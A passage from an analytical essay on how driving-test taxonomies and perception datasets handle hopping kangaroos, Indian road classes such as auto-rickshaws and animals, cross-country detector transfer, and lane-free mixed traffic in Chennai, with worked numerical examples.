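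Virtual cameras about 1.5 m above the road and 10 to 50 m from the animals produced 17,000 depth images. Each point in a depth image records a distance, so the system doesn't have to estimate distance from the position of the animal's feet. A stereo camera or a laser scanner (lidar) can supply this data. The researchers used 12,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing, and added noise to make them more like real sensor output. Their detector was a neural network that proposes regions of an image, scores each one as kangaroo or not, and adjusts a box around the animal.

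| Method | Average precision, simulated images | Average precision, real images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older method with hand-designed features | 54.5% | 20% |
| Shallower neural network | 89.3% | 54.7% |
| Deeper neural network | 92.1% | 86.2% |

Average precision measures how well a detector finds the animals without raising false alarms, across all confidence thresholds. It does not measure the share of kangaroos found or crashes avoided. The best detector's score also varied with the viewing angle, from 92.5% for kangaroos seen from the side to 72.2% for those seen from behind.

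The two neural networks scored within 3 percentage points of each other on simulated images but more than 30 points apart on real ones. A developer with only the simulated results could easily have chosen the worse one because it was faster, processing 17 images a second against 9. The deeper network's score of 86.2% on the real images is encouraging because it had never trained on a real kangaroo image. But there were only a little over 250 real images, all taken in an urban setting at night with a Microsoft Kinect, a games accessory that measures depth over a few metres.

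The experiment also differed greatly from a car braking on a highway. At 9 images a second, a car at 100 km/h travels about 3 m between images. Braking at 0.774 g, it needs about 51 m to stop even with no delay, slightly more than the greatest distance in the simulated set. Saleh and colleagues scored the boxes the detector drew in separate images. They did not test whether it could follow an animal through a leap or trigger the brakes in time.

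More recent animal detectors also have regional limits. Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing*, trained a detector on more than 12,000 heat images of deer from one town in North Carolina. It reached 98.8% on a similar measure but detects only deer, though the team plans to add other animals. Momoh and Ahmed (2026), in *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions*, turned 514 ordinary photographs into artificial heat images of deer, sables and weasels. They describe all three as common in the American Midwest, although the sable lives in northern Asia. The detectors they trained on artificial images were tested on other artificial images, so the results are weaker evidence about real roads than the Australian test.

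### Kangaroo detection in 2025 and 2026

The Parliament of Victoria's *Wildlife roadstrike in Victoria* (2025) concluded that carmakers had generally developed in-vehicle detection for pedestrians or large animals such as deer, and that kangaroos' bouncing still confused most sensors. It based this on a literature review by the New South Wales transport department, not on new vehicle tests. The committee nevertheless thought the technology had significant potential.

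The Indian carmaker Mahindra has gone furthest in detecting a local animal, the cow. *Mahindra's ADAS can detect cattle, could it work for kangaroos in Australia?* (Megan C, 2026) describes a driver-assistance system that uses five radars and a camera and recognises cows at least 100 cm tall and 50 cm wide. It reportedly took about three years to develop. A Mahindra engineer saw no fundamental obstacle to adding kangaroos, but the company had not announced a production system that detects them. Although Mahindra says it has calibrated the technology for Australian roads, CarSauce's *Updated 2026 Mahindra Scorpio Arrives In Australia With Standard Level 2 ADAS* lists emergency braking for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and does not mention animals.

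A car can sometimes stop for a kangaroo without a kangaroo-specific feature. CleanTechnica's *Can Tesla Autopilot Detect a Hopping Kangaroo* (2021) presents videos from two owners. In one, a Tesla using the company's driver assistance came to a full stop for a small kangaroo that had paused in its path. In the other, the car didn't stop in time, and its headlight was damaged. Two videos are too few to estimate a success rate, and the kangaroo that paused was the easier case.

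Zuduo Zheng, a transport engineer at the University of Queensland, reports more than 500 safety-critical events during daily use of Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving system in Queensland, with a driver ready to intervene (*We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, 2026). The recurring problems he lists include school-zone speed limits, railway crossings, merging and e-scooter riders, but not animals. Zheng doesn't say how many kangaroos the car encountered, so it is unclear whether the system handled them well or met very few. He argues that everyday situations deserve priority over rare ones because they caused most of the trouble he saw.

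Detecting animals is easier with a fixed camera, which covers one place and can be set up for one species. The Victorian committee reported that a roadside camera at a cassowary crossing in northern Queensland identified the large flightless birds with 97% accuracy and switched on a warning sign. Drivers slowed by an average of 6.6 km/h. This suggests that image recognition can identify unusual Australian animals, but a system in a moving car has less time to do so, and the background constantly changes.

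### Counting moose, kangaroos, deer and cattle

Kangaroo collisions are frequent, but the usual figure of 20,000 a year deserves some caution because sources differ on what it counts. CarAdvice gives it as the number of insurance claims in 2009, Volvo as an annual number of strikes in 2015, and Saleh and colleagues as the number of collisions in 2015 alone. More recently, one insurer, NRMA Insurance, recorded more than 15,000 animal-collision claims in 2025, Megan C reports. Kangaroos were involved in 84% of them, or at least 12,600 claims.

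Twenty moose crashes a day would be about 7,300 a year, so on these rough national totals, a list ranked by number of collisions could put kangaroos ahead of moose. Magnusson ranked animals by severity, asking which ones a system should detect first to save the most lives. That is a defensible choice for a safety engineer, and it would have favoured moose even if he had looked at the Australian figures.

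Kangaroo crashes can kill people. Police in Victoria counted 1,265 road deaths in the five years to the end of 2024, of which about 20 (1.6%) were in crashes where hitting or avoiding a wild animal was a factor. Police also recorded 921 injury crashes in which a vehicle struck a wild animal, 74% of them on roads with limits of 80 km/h or more. These figures cover all wild animals, but the state's main wildlife rescue charity found that kangaroos made up 50% to 60% of its road cases. That is a lower share than in the insurance claims, probably because a small animal can be badly hurt without damaging a car.

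In the United States, the equivalent animal is the deer. Puppala and colleagues cite about 1.3 million deer-related insurance claims in the year to June 2024, or 72% of all animal-collision claims. A developer who used only American claims would reasonably start with deer and have little reason to study animals that hop.

Stray cattle in India stay on the ground, so they don't cause the leaping error, but they may stand in the road for a long time or walk along it. Camels in the Gulf states have long legs and high bodies, as moose do, so a moose dummy would be a fair first approximation in a camel crash test, though a poor one for a kangaroo. Ranking these animals by risk would require police or hospital figures collected in the same way in each country. Victoria doesn't have such figures even for its own wildlife, because rescue groups, insurers, councils and road authorities keep separate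 records, and the committee found that many collisions appear in none of them.

The frequencies also change. The charity's road cases rose by 288% in ten years, and the committee heard that new housing was trapping kangaroos between busy roads. An exposure figure measured before the houses were built could be badly out of date a few years later.

### Was the taxonomy at fault?

The argument that the Volvo case shows a parochial taxonomy starts from accurate facts. Volvo developed its first animal detection on large Swedish animals, as its own engineer explained, and the system had trouble with kangaroos in Australia. Pickett had no motive to invent that trouble, but Volvo released no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how serious it was.

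The argument then depends on the trouble coming from something that works for moose and fails for kangaroos, which is likely. Either the ground-contact error or a database of shapes with too few hopping kangaroos would explain such a difference. More pictures would fix the gap in the training data, but not the ground-contact error, which is a fault in the method.

Volvo's public statements suggest that its engineers already knew about the problem and would have learned nothing new from a fuller list of test conditions. Magnusson talked about jumping some four years before the ABC report and said openly that the first version would leave kangaroos out. Volvo then sent a team to film them, and after 18 months it was still struggling. These statements weaken the case that the engineers overlooked the problem because their taxonomy had no place for a hopping animal.

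The American crash typology of 2007 has two animal scenarios, and the German six-layer model also includes animals, so both had a place for a kangaroo. That doesn't make them adequate, because a list that doesn't distinguish how animals move could still mislead a developer who knew less about kangaroos than Volvo did.

Human drivers also hit thousands of kangaroos a year, so an ADS that sometimes hits one isn't necessarily worse than a person. This affects the pass mark more than the list of scenarios. No driver can avoid an animal that leaps from behind a tree 15 m ahead of a car at 100 km/h, so it would be pointless for a test to require it. But a careful driver can slow down when a kangaroo is standing on the verge, or at dusk, as Australia's motoring association advises. The association also advises drivers to brake instead of swerving if an animal is on or near the road. Useful tests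 would therefore vary where the animal is before it moves and how long it has been visible, as well as how high it hops.

Adding labels could also give false confidence. The essay *Domesticating* (2026) argues that engineers turn the habits of species into behaviour labels and lose sight of how animals, roads and habitats are related. In a road test, for example, a "hopping kangaroo" entry could become one model animal crossing one flat road. Coulson, a zoologist who gave evidence to the Victorian committee, lists six species that vehicles most often hit, from the red kangaroo to the swamp wallaby. These species differ considerably in body size, and their posture varies too.

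A fairly simple experiment could show whether a driving-test taxonomy needs a separate dimension for hopping. Testers would move a kangaroo dummy across a road twice at the same speed and in the same posture, once with its feet on the ground and once with them half a metre up. If the car braked later for the raised dummy, the height of the feet would be the cause, and a list that recorded only "animal, crossing" would omit it. If the car braked equally late both times, the problem would be recognising kangaroos, and better training data would be the first thing to try.

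## Road users and road edges in European and Indian image datasets

The Australian kangaroo detector was trained on simulated animals because labelled pictures of real ones were scarce. Most camera systems are trained on photographs of real streets in which people have outlined and named the objects. The list of names limits what the system can report and which of its mistakes are counted.

In semantic segmentation, a neural network assigns every pixel of a picture a class from a fixed list, with one output for each class. During training, software compares the network's prediction for each pixel with a person's label and adjusts the network to make the correct class more likely. If the list has no class for cows, the network has no output for them and will label a cow's pixels as something else, such as "car" or "vegetation". To add cows later, engineers have to add an output and train it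 on labelled cows. Bhargava (2019), in *On Generalizing Detection Models for Unconstrained Environments*, met this problem when adapting an American object detector to Indian roads. The class lists didn't match, so the network needed a separate output stage for the Indian classes.

### Where Cityscapes puts an animal

In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) introduced a set of street pictures that many later studies use as a standard. They drove through 50 cities, most in Germany and the rest in neighbouring countries, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined everything in 5,000 of the pictures, spending more than an hour and a half on each. They labelled another 20,000 in less detail.

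Cityscapes has 30 classes, which Cordts and colleagues chose for their frequency, their relevance, the work needed to label them and their compatibility with older datasets. They excluded the rarest classes from scoring, which uses the remaining 19.

Animals fall outside the 19 scored classes, in a class called "dynamic" that also covers movable rubbish bins, pushchairs, luggage, chairs and tables. "Dynamic" is one of the dataset's several residual, or "void", classes. Another, "static", includes mountains, street lights and permanently mounted commercial signs. Void pixels don't affect training or the score, so a network isn't penalised for labelling a cow as road. The rules label a person on horseback as a "rider", which is a scored class, but the horse as an animal, which is void.

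The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which Cordts and colleagues calculate for each class over the whole test set:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number it misses. Suppose the test pictures contain 1,000 pixels of cars. The network finds 800 of them, misses 200, and marks 100 pixels of a cow as car. Its IoU for cars is 800/1,100, or 73%. If the cow is labelled void, the 100 wrong pixels are not counted and the IoU rises to 800/1,000, or 80%, although the network has made the same mistake.

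Mean intersection over union is the average of these scores over all classes. Each class has equal weight, so traffic lights, which fill very few pixels, count as much as the road.

Cityscapes also defines "road" as the surface on which cars usually drive, typically ending at a kerb, a rail track or a parking area. It classes grass, soil and sand as "terrain", meaning areas that are not meant for driving. These definitions assume that what the ground is made of determines whether vehicles belong on it. That is sensible in a German city centre but can be wrong where the dirt beside the road is part of the route.

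### What the Indian dataset adds

*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) presents the India Driving Dataset, built from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. The dataset has 10,004 labelled pictures and 34 labels, including new ones for auto-rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis), animals, billboards and kerbs. One example picture shows a herd of buffalo on the road at dusk, and every buffalo would be labelled void under the Cityscapes rules.

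IDD also divides flat ground differently. "Road" is ground that is safe to drive on, "drivable fallback" is ground that a vehicle can cross but perhaps not safely, and "non-drivable fallback" is flat ground that is not suitable for driving. Varma and colleagues introduced the distinction after seeing that networks trained on Cityscapes often labelled the flat ground beside Indian roads as road.

The word "fallback" marks a residual category, and IDD has others, including one for vehicles that fit no named class. Unlike in Cityscapes, the network trains on these classes and its score includes them. But it may not learn them well. In the baseline test, the IoU for "vehicle fallback" was below 25%. The class is still one of 13 in a later release for object detection, IIIT Hyderabad's *IDD117K Detection Dataset*.

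Some labels, such as those for parking areas, caravans and trailers, were hard to apply even with written definitions and example pictures. Varma and colleagues found these labels impossible to define precisely because Indian scenes and vehicles vary so much, so they arranged the dataset's labels in a hierarchy of four levels, with 7, 16, 26 and 30 labels. Each broader level merges the labels that are easiest to confuse, so an annotator's doubt about whether something is a caravan or a trailer no longer matters once both belong to the same group. *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (Renji, Kruthika K and colleagues, 2025) lists the broadest seven labels as drivable, non-drivable, living things, vehicles, roadside objects, far objects and sky.

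Merging labels also makes the task easier. The same network had a mean IoU of 66.6% with 26 labels, 72.6% with 16 and 85.9% with 7. But "drivable" presumably includes both the road and the doubtful ground beside it, and "living things" both people and buffalo. A system that scores well with 7 labels might therefore be unable to make the distinctions that were the reason for having an Indian dataset.

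Before labelling any Indian pictures, the annotators practised by relabelling pictures from Cityscapes. Their supervisors showed them where they had differed from the original labels, and they repeated the exercise until they matched more than 95% of the original labels. This makes the datasets easier to compare, because a difference in scores is less likely to come from different labelling habits. However, the annotators also learned what counts as a sidewalk or a wall from German streets. Indian practice shaped the labels added for the Indian dataset much more than those it shares with Cityscapes.

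### Trained in one country, tested in another

Varma and colleagues then trained the same type of network separately on Cityscapes, IDD and Berkeley DeepDrive, an American set of dashboard-camera images. They scored the networks only on 16 labels the datasets share, such as road, person, car and sky.

| Network trained on | Mean IoU on Cityscapes | Mean IoU on IDD | Mean IoU on Berkeley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
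| Cityscapes | 76% | 34% | not reported |
| IDD | 49% | 70% | 44% |
| Berkeley | not reported | 32% | 60% |

The network trained on Cityscapes scores 76% on German pictures but only 34% on Indian ones. This 42-point drop may also reflect differences in how hard the pictures are, not just unfamiliar streets, so it is fairer to compare networks on the same pictures. On Indian pictures, the German-trained network scores 36 points below the one trained locally. The Indian-trained network scores below the locally trained one by 27 points on German pictures and 16 points on American ones.

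Varma and colleagues conclude that training on IDD transfers better to Cityscapes than the reverse, and these gaps are consistent with that. The variety of Indian streets may well be the reason, but so may the larger number of training images, about 7,000 from IDD against 2,975 from Cityscapes.

The Berkeley figure of 32% needs some caution because that network scored zero on five of the 16 labels in India: sidewalk, wall, fence, traffic sign and traffic light. On American pictures it scored 52% on signs and 58% on lights, and the Cityscapes network scored 19% and 8% on the Indian ones. Indian signs look different, but hardly different enough for a working network to find none. An error in matching the two label lists could produce such zeros, though Varma and colleagues don't discuss them. Without those five labels, the Berkeley network averages 46% on Indian pictures, and the IDD network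 averages 56% on American ones. The IDD network still scores higher, but the gap is smaller than in the table.

Much of what a network learns in one country is still useful in another. Bhargava gave an object detector trained on Berkeley images a new output stage and trained only that stage on IDD. The detector scored 24.3%, about three-quarters of the 31.6% that a detector trained on IDD throughout reached.

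### What the drop measures

The 42-point drop mainly measures how differently the same kinds of things look and are arranged in the two places, because the 16 shared labels don't include auto-rickshaws or animals. Missing classes could still have a small indirect effect. A network without a label for auto-rickshaws may classify them as cars, which lowers its score for cars if those pixels are counted. Varma and colleagues don't specify whether they excluded such pixels.

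The scores for single labels are more informative than the average. The Cityscapes network scores 81% for people in Germany but 30% in India, while the IDD network scores 73% in India and 74% in Germany. For safety, that 30% is more worrying than the average, since people are what a vehicle most needs to recognise.

The Cityscapes network's score for sky also falls on the Indian images, from 94% to 68%. Auto-rickshaws, habits and road layouts can't explain that. The Berkeley network scored 94% on the same Indian skies, so dust, smog or a camera that renders bright areas differently is a less likely cause than too narrow a range of weather and light in Cityscapes. If that narrow range is the cause, more varied pictures from Europe or America could reverse part of the drop without new pictures from India.

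Differences in resolution probably explain only a few points. Cityscapes pictures are 2,048 pixels wide, while IDD pictures average 1,678. When Cordts and colleagues halved the resolution of their pictures, the score of one network fell from 65.3% to 61.9%, and the difference between the two datasets is much smaller than a half. (Severe shrinking may matter far more. Renji and colleagues reduced IDD pictures to 480 by 240 pixels and reached at best 65% on the seven broadest labels, against the earlier 85.9%, though they also used different networks.)

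The camera is harder to rule out, because each team used its own. Some evidence suggests that a new camera alone needn't lower scores drastically. Cordts and colleagues tested a Cityscapes network, without retraining, on older street pictures from Cambridge and Karlsruhe, and it roughly matched or beat the best results reported for methods specialised in those datasets. They don't report what the network would have scored after training on those pictures, so the change of dataset may have lowered its score, but nothing suggests a drop as large as the one in India. Within Cityscapes, scores differed by less than 1.5 points between regions and between small and large cities.

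Together, these checks make it likely that Indian streets account for a good part of the drop, but they don't show exactly how much. Measuring that would require images taken with the same camera in both countries, with equal numbers from each used for training.

### German and American cars

Detection accuracy can drop between two countries for a much simpler reason. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied detectors that use lidar to draw three-dimensional boxes around cars. They trained one on KITTI, a dataset from around Karlsruhe, and tested it on Waymo's dataset from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On the easiest cases, its average precision in three dimensions was 11.9%, against 85.3% for a detector trained on Waymo's data.

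Much of this apparent near-total failure came from boxes of the wrong size. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box, again measured as intersection over union, is more than 0.7. For example, a detector trained on German cars might place a box 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high entirely inside the true box of an American pickup, which is 5 m long, 2 m wide and 1.9 m high (invented but realistic sizes). Seen from above, the overlap is 7.2/10 = 0.72, which passes. In three dimensions it is 10.8/19 = 0.57, which fails, so the pickup counts as missed. This fits the real results, which were considerably better from above, at 45.2%.

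Wang and colleagues corrected the detectors using the average size of local cars, which anyone can get from sales or registration figures, and this raised average precision on the easy cases by 41.4 points. They call car size the primary obstacle, though the datasets also used different laser scanners. Eskandar (2024) supports their main point in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D*, which tested nine detectors and found that adjusting their initial box sizes was crucial when moving between places and needed no retraining.

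In taxonomy terms, this is a wrong range, because the detector has the right class but the wrong sizes for it. No fix this simple would repair the drop in India, where a network scores lower on people, buses and the sky. But the example is a good reason not to treat a large drop as proof of a deep difference between two countries' roads.

### How often the Indian classes occur

A new label is useful only if the pictures contain enough examples of it. *DriveIndia* (Kumar, Reddy and Rajalakshmi, 2025) contains 66,986 pictures recorded over more than 3,400 km in southern India, with boxes labelling 24 classes. Its results for single classes come from 6,700 pictures kept for validation, and a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

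| Class | Labelled objects | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 11,959 | 94.5% |
| Auto-rickshaw | 3,242 | 94.0% |
| Pothole | 358 | 49.7% |
| Animal | 135 | 76.9% |
| Unmarked speed bump | 41 | 45.4% |
| Pushcart | 29 | 39.1% |

Cityscapes has no class for auto-rickshaws, but given a class and thousands of local images, the detector finds them almost as well as cars. It still does badly on unmarked speed bumps, which also have a class. More examples would probably help, but they wouldn't be enough on their own, since potholes have more examples than animals and a much lower score. Potholes are hard to detect even when labelled because they are small and look much like the road around them.

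Animals make up about 0.3% of the labelled objects and appear in 62 of the 6,700 pictures. Using such figures to measure exposure is risky, as a second dataset from southern India shows. Iyer, Rathinagiriswaran and Jyothikamalesh S (2026), in *RoadscapesQA*, labelled almost 9,000 pictures from Coimbatore, Kochi and the highway between them. Only 26 of the roughly 56,000 labelled objects were animals, about a sixth of the share in Kumar and colleagues' data. The two datasets differed in their routes, times of day, class lists and ways of choosing pictures. A tester who needs to know how often vehicles meet cattle would have to count encounters per kilometre on the roads in question.

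Rarity also affects which classes Indian researchers use. In *IDD-3D*, Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues (2022) labelled 17 kinds of object in lidar recordings from Hyderabad, but trained and scored their detectors on only ten. None of the ten is for animals, although they mention animals on the road as something that sets Indian scenes apart. Like the German team, they probably had too few examples. The void class in Cityscapes is therefore weak evidence that European researchers overlook animals, because any team that keeps only the frequent classes is likely to leave them out.

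Dokania and colleagues also tested whether foreign data helps. They trained a detector first on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, and then on their own Hyderabad recordings. Compared with a detector trained on the Hyderabad data alone, its average precision was higher for buses (78% against 59%) but lower for pedestrians (22% against 29%). The average over all ten classes was only slightly higher, at 52% against 50%.

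Images from India don't always show dense traffic. Varma and colleagues counted almost twice as many road users in IDD as in Cityscapes, but IDD also has twice as many finely labelled images, so the number per image is probably about the same. The Hyderabad recordings seem more crowded. Dokania and colleagues show moments with 50 to 60 or more objects around the car, whereas 20 to 30 counts as dense in other datasets.

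### Has the drop shrunk?

The transfer scores from 2018 are out of date for current software. Networks now typically train on far larger and more varied image collections before training on street data, so they probably perform better on images from other countries.

Training on local pictures still made a large difference in 2025. That November, the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru released 26,646 pictures from the city's street cameras, with 1.8 million boxes marking vehicles in 14 classes (IISc, 2025). The accompanying report, *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), compares detectors trained on these pictures with detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. On cars, buses and trucks, which both collections include, the best local detector scored 0.67 and its COCO equivalent 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Street cameras view traffic from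 above, unlike most everyday photographs, so some of that gap would probably appear with street cameras in Munich as well.

Some newer detectors accept free text. The user types "auto-rickshaw" or "buffalo", and the program searches the picture for matching parts, so a new class doesn't need a new output. This could let a system report objects outside a fixed list, although someone still has to think of the word and the program still has to recognise the object. Iyer and colleagues used such a detector, YOLO-World, to propose boxes for common classes such as cars and buses. Four people then checked and corrected the boxes, so readers can't tell from the finished labels how well the detector did by itself.

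Iyer and colleagues also put questions about Indian road pictures to four general models that take both images and text, without training them on the dataset. The best model answered 66.7% of the counting questions correctly, but some of those were yes-or-no questions, which guessing gets right about half the time. The researchers classed more than half of each model's answers about an object's colour or type as hallucinations. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. The study had no matching questions about European streets, so the errors can't be attributed to the pictures showing Indian roads.

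None of these newer studies trains a system on European streets and tests it on Indian ones, so they don't show whether the 2018 drop has shrunk. Researchers could do a rough, inexpensive check by giving a current free-text model the 16 shared labels as words, running it on both Cityscapes and IDD, and comparing the scores, especially those for people. They would have to make sure the model had not been trained on either dataset, which is difficult because both have been public for years.

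## Dense mixed traffic, where marked lanes do not organise movement

A system has to predict where motorcycles and auto-rickshaws will go, as well as recognise them. Test scenarios describe movement with terms such as "following", "lane change" and "cut-in", which engineers usually define by lanes. A vehicle follows the one ahead in its own lane, a lane change takes it into the next lane, and a cut-in is a lane change that ends in front of another vehicle.

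In mixed traffic, vehicles of very different sizes and speeds share the road with pedestrians and sometimes animals. In South Asian cities, this traffic is often also non-lane-based, meaning drivers and riders position themselves by the available gaps rather than the marked lanes. A taxonomy's lane-based terms may then have no clear meaning, which would make them inapplicable dimensions.

### Which parts of a cut-in need a lane

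According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024), UN Regulation 157 describes a cut-in by the forward speeds of the two vehicles and the sideways speed of the one cutting in, which stays constant until that vehicle has moved 3.5 m sideways, the width of one lane. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) gives another list from earlier work, which adds each vehicle's lane, the other vehicle's offset within its lane, the distance at which the manoeuvre starts and the distance over which it takes place.

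The regulation also has to define when a cut-in starts to count. In the copy on Lexploria, a legal research site, the time to collision is measured at "lane intrusion", and the sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. A draft EU rule set the moment at 30 cm inside the automated vehicle's lane. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) calls the 30 cm threshold arbitrary and recommends considering the other road user's sideways speed and distance.

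| Term | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| forward speed, sideways speed, distance ahead | a direction of travel |
| "own lane", "adjacent lane" | lanes that vehicles actually follow |
| sideways movement of 3.5 m | lanes of a known width |
| offset within the lane | a lane centre |
| moment of lane intrusion | a lane edge |

According to UNECE, Regulation 157 applies only to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. So this is not a fault in the regulation, but it becomes a problem when someone reuses the regulation's scenarios for a city street.

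### Chennai, Delhi and Noida from the air

*Beyond Lanes* (Agrawal, Asaithambi and colleagues, 2026) analyses 36 minutes of drone footage showing about 5,900 vehicles on Anna Salai, a main road in Chennai. Several drones filmed a 550 m stretch of the road on the morning of 26 June 2023. The road is nominally six lanes wide, with a central divider.

| Vehicle | Share of traffic | Median width | Median time gap when following | Median distance when stopped |
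| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-wheeler | 70.8% | 0.73 m | 0.49 s | 0.55 m |
| Car | 20.4% | 1.85 m | 1.21 s | 1.32 m |
| Auto-rickshaw | 7.3% | 1.35 m | 0.81 s | 0.83 m |

Buses and trucks made up most of the rest. The heavy buses and trucks had a median width of 2.92 m, four times the width of a motorcycle.

To measure these gaps, Agrawal and colleagues defined "following" without reference to lanes. They counted a vehicle ahead as a possible leader if its width overlapped the follower's, meaning that the sideways distance between their centres was no more than half the sum of their widths. They then chose the nearest such vehicle. Under this definition, a motorcycle can gain or lose a leader by moving half a metre sideways.

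Vehicles also travelled abreast within the width of a lane. In one strip 20 m long and 3 m wide, the researchers measured 0.333 vehicles per square metre, or about 20 vehicles. Most were motorcycles, which are about 2 m long. Twenty motorcycles in single file would take up 40 m even with no gaps, so the vehicles must have averaged at least two abreast.

In congestion, two-wheelers averaged 2.5 m/s and cars 2.0 m/s, as one would expect if riders were filtering through the queue. The cars hardly moved sideways. Half of their measured sideways speeds were between about 2 cm/s in one direction and 3 cm/s in the other, compared with about 9 and 12 cm/s for two-wheelers. Two-wheelers therefore seem to account for much of the departure from lanes in this traffic.

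The traffic mix in Chennai isn't typical of all Indian cities. *Microscopic Vehicle Trajectory Datasets from UAV-collected Video for Heterogeneous, Area-Based Urban Traffic* (Ali, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents six sets of drone recordings from Delhi and neighbouring Noida. Two-wheelers made up 31% to 45% of the traffic in these recordings, and cars 35% to 41%. The average speed ranged from 11 km/h in one congested Delhi recording to 36 km/h in another. A test range based on Chennai alone could therefore be wrong for Delhi.

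### A motorcycle between a bus and an auto-rickshaw

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) on a carriageway 7 m wide with no lane markings, where all the traffic is going the same way. The car's centre is 4.0 m from the left edge. Ahead of it, a bus occupies the leftmost 3 m, and an auto-rickshaw occupies the space from 5.2 to 6.55 m, measured from the same edge.

A motorcycle is riding behind the auto-rickshaw at 6 m/s. Its centre is at 6.0 m, and its back wheel is 5 m ahead of the car's front bumper. It drifts left at 0.5 m/s until it reaches 4.1 m, lined up with the gap between the bus and the auto-rickshaw. (The car, the auto-rickshaw and the motorcycle have the median widths from Chennai. The other numbers are invented.)

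Anyone who wants to record this as a cut-in first has to invent some lanes. The number of lanes decides whether a cut-in happens at all:

| Assumed lanes | Does the motorcycle enter the car's lane? | When is it 30 cm inside? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two of 3.5 m | No, both are in the right-hand lane throughout | never |
| Three of 2.33 m | Yes | after 2.5 s |
| Four of 1.75 m | Yes | after 1.4 s |

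If the car doesn't brake, it will hit the motorcycle after 2.5 seconds. With two lanes, the record contains a collision but no cut-in, while with three lanes the cut-in starts to count at about the moment of impact.

The other lane-based values are no better. Moving the motorcycle sideways by the standard 3.5 m would put it at a lateral position of 2.5 m, directly behind the bus or overlapping it. With two lanes, the motorcycle is 0.75 m from the centre of its lane before it starts to drift. That is twice the 0.375 m threshold in Regulation 157, so the first model driver would react to a rider who was going straight ahead.

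The same event can be described without any lanes:

- **Lateral clearance:** there is 0.71 m between the side of the car and the side of the motorcycle at the start. This falls to zero after 1.4 seconds.
- **Relative speed:** the car is closing at 2 m/s from behind, and the motorcycle is closing at 0.5 m/s from the side.
- **Distance ahead:** this is 5 m at the start and 2.2 m when the lateral clearance reaches zero.
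- **Free space:** the gap between the bus and the auto-rickshaw is 2.2 m wide. It leaves the motorcycle 0.73 m on each side but would leave the car only 0.35 m in total.

Every value is now defined, and a tester can vary each one. The free space also helps explain why the motorcycle moves left and why the car can't follow it through.

This description can also be used to test timing. Suppose the car takes 1.15 seconds to begin braking, as the model driver does. If it reacts only once the motorcycle is in its path, the gap is 2.2 m, but the car moves 2.3 m closer before it starts braking, so it hits the motorcycle. If it reacts when the drift begins, it still has 2.7 m left when it starts braking, and gentle braking of about 0.7 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision.

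Time to collision alone would be a poor measure of such events. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated cut-ins based on recordings from German motorways. In some simulations, the other vehicle hit the automated vehicle from the side, and time to collision was never calculated because the other vehicle was never in front. Side contact is presumably a greater concern where motorcycles pass within a metre of cars.

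### Measuring traffic by area

Traffic engineers face a similar problem when they measure how full a road is. The usual figure is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane, which makes little sense when a lane holds one bus or three motorcycles side by side. One replacement is area occupancy, the share of the road surface that vehicles cover. *Analysis of Heterogeneous Vehicular Traffic* (2023) writes it as

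AO = (ρ₁a₁ + ρ₂a₂)/W

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the numbers of cars and motorcycles per metre of road, a₁ and a₂ are the areas they cover, and W is the width of the road. With the median sizes from Chennai, a car covers 8.2 m² and a motorcycle 1.5 m². On 100 m of a 7 m road, 40 cars cover 47% of the surface, while 10 cars and 30 motorcycles cover 18%. A plain count gives 40 vehicles in both cases.

Occupancy, an older measure, is the share of time that vehicles cover a detector in the road. *An areal continuum model for mixed traffic* (2024) notes that in mixed traffic occupancy rises with road width, whereas area occupancy does not. The paper also uses areal density, the number of vehicles per square metre, which is how Agrawal and colleagues measured Chennai's traffic.

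These measures describe a stretch of road rather than a manoeuvre, and they can be misleading. In one place on Anna Salai, the density was 0.036 vehicles per square metre and traffic moved at 0.5 m/s. In another, the density was more than twice as high, yet traffic moved at 8.6 m/s. Large vehicles in the slower place had left gaps that even smaller vehicles couldn't reach. A tester who varied only density would miss this difference, so the description also needs to include the widths of the gaps.

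Some traffic simulators locate each vehicle by dividing the road into narrow strips and recording which strips it covers. With 0.5 m strips, a motorcycle 0.73 m wide covers two or three, depending on its position. Strips are easy to compute with, but they round every sideways position. Drone recordings make this rounding unnecessary, since the average sideways error in the Chennai data was about 5 cm.

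Some features of traffic stay the same when drivers ignore lanes. The stop-and-go waves in Chennai moved backwards through the traffic at 3.7 to 4.6 m/s, within the range of roughly 3.3 to 5.6 m/s that earlier studies found in a variety of traffic. A model from a German motorway might therefore describe the overall behaviour of a traffic jam in India fairly well.

### Behaviour labels from Hyderabad and lidar from Bengaluru

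Datasets of Indian traffic also record what road users do. *METEOR* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2021) labels 1,250 one-minute videos filmed from two cars in and around Hyderabad. The videos show 16 kinds of road user, with up to 40 road users in a single frame. Its behaviour labels include yielding, zigzagging, overtaking and rule-breaking such as running a red light.

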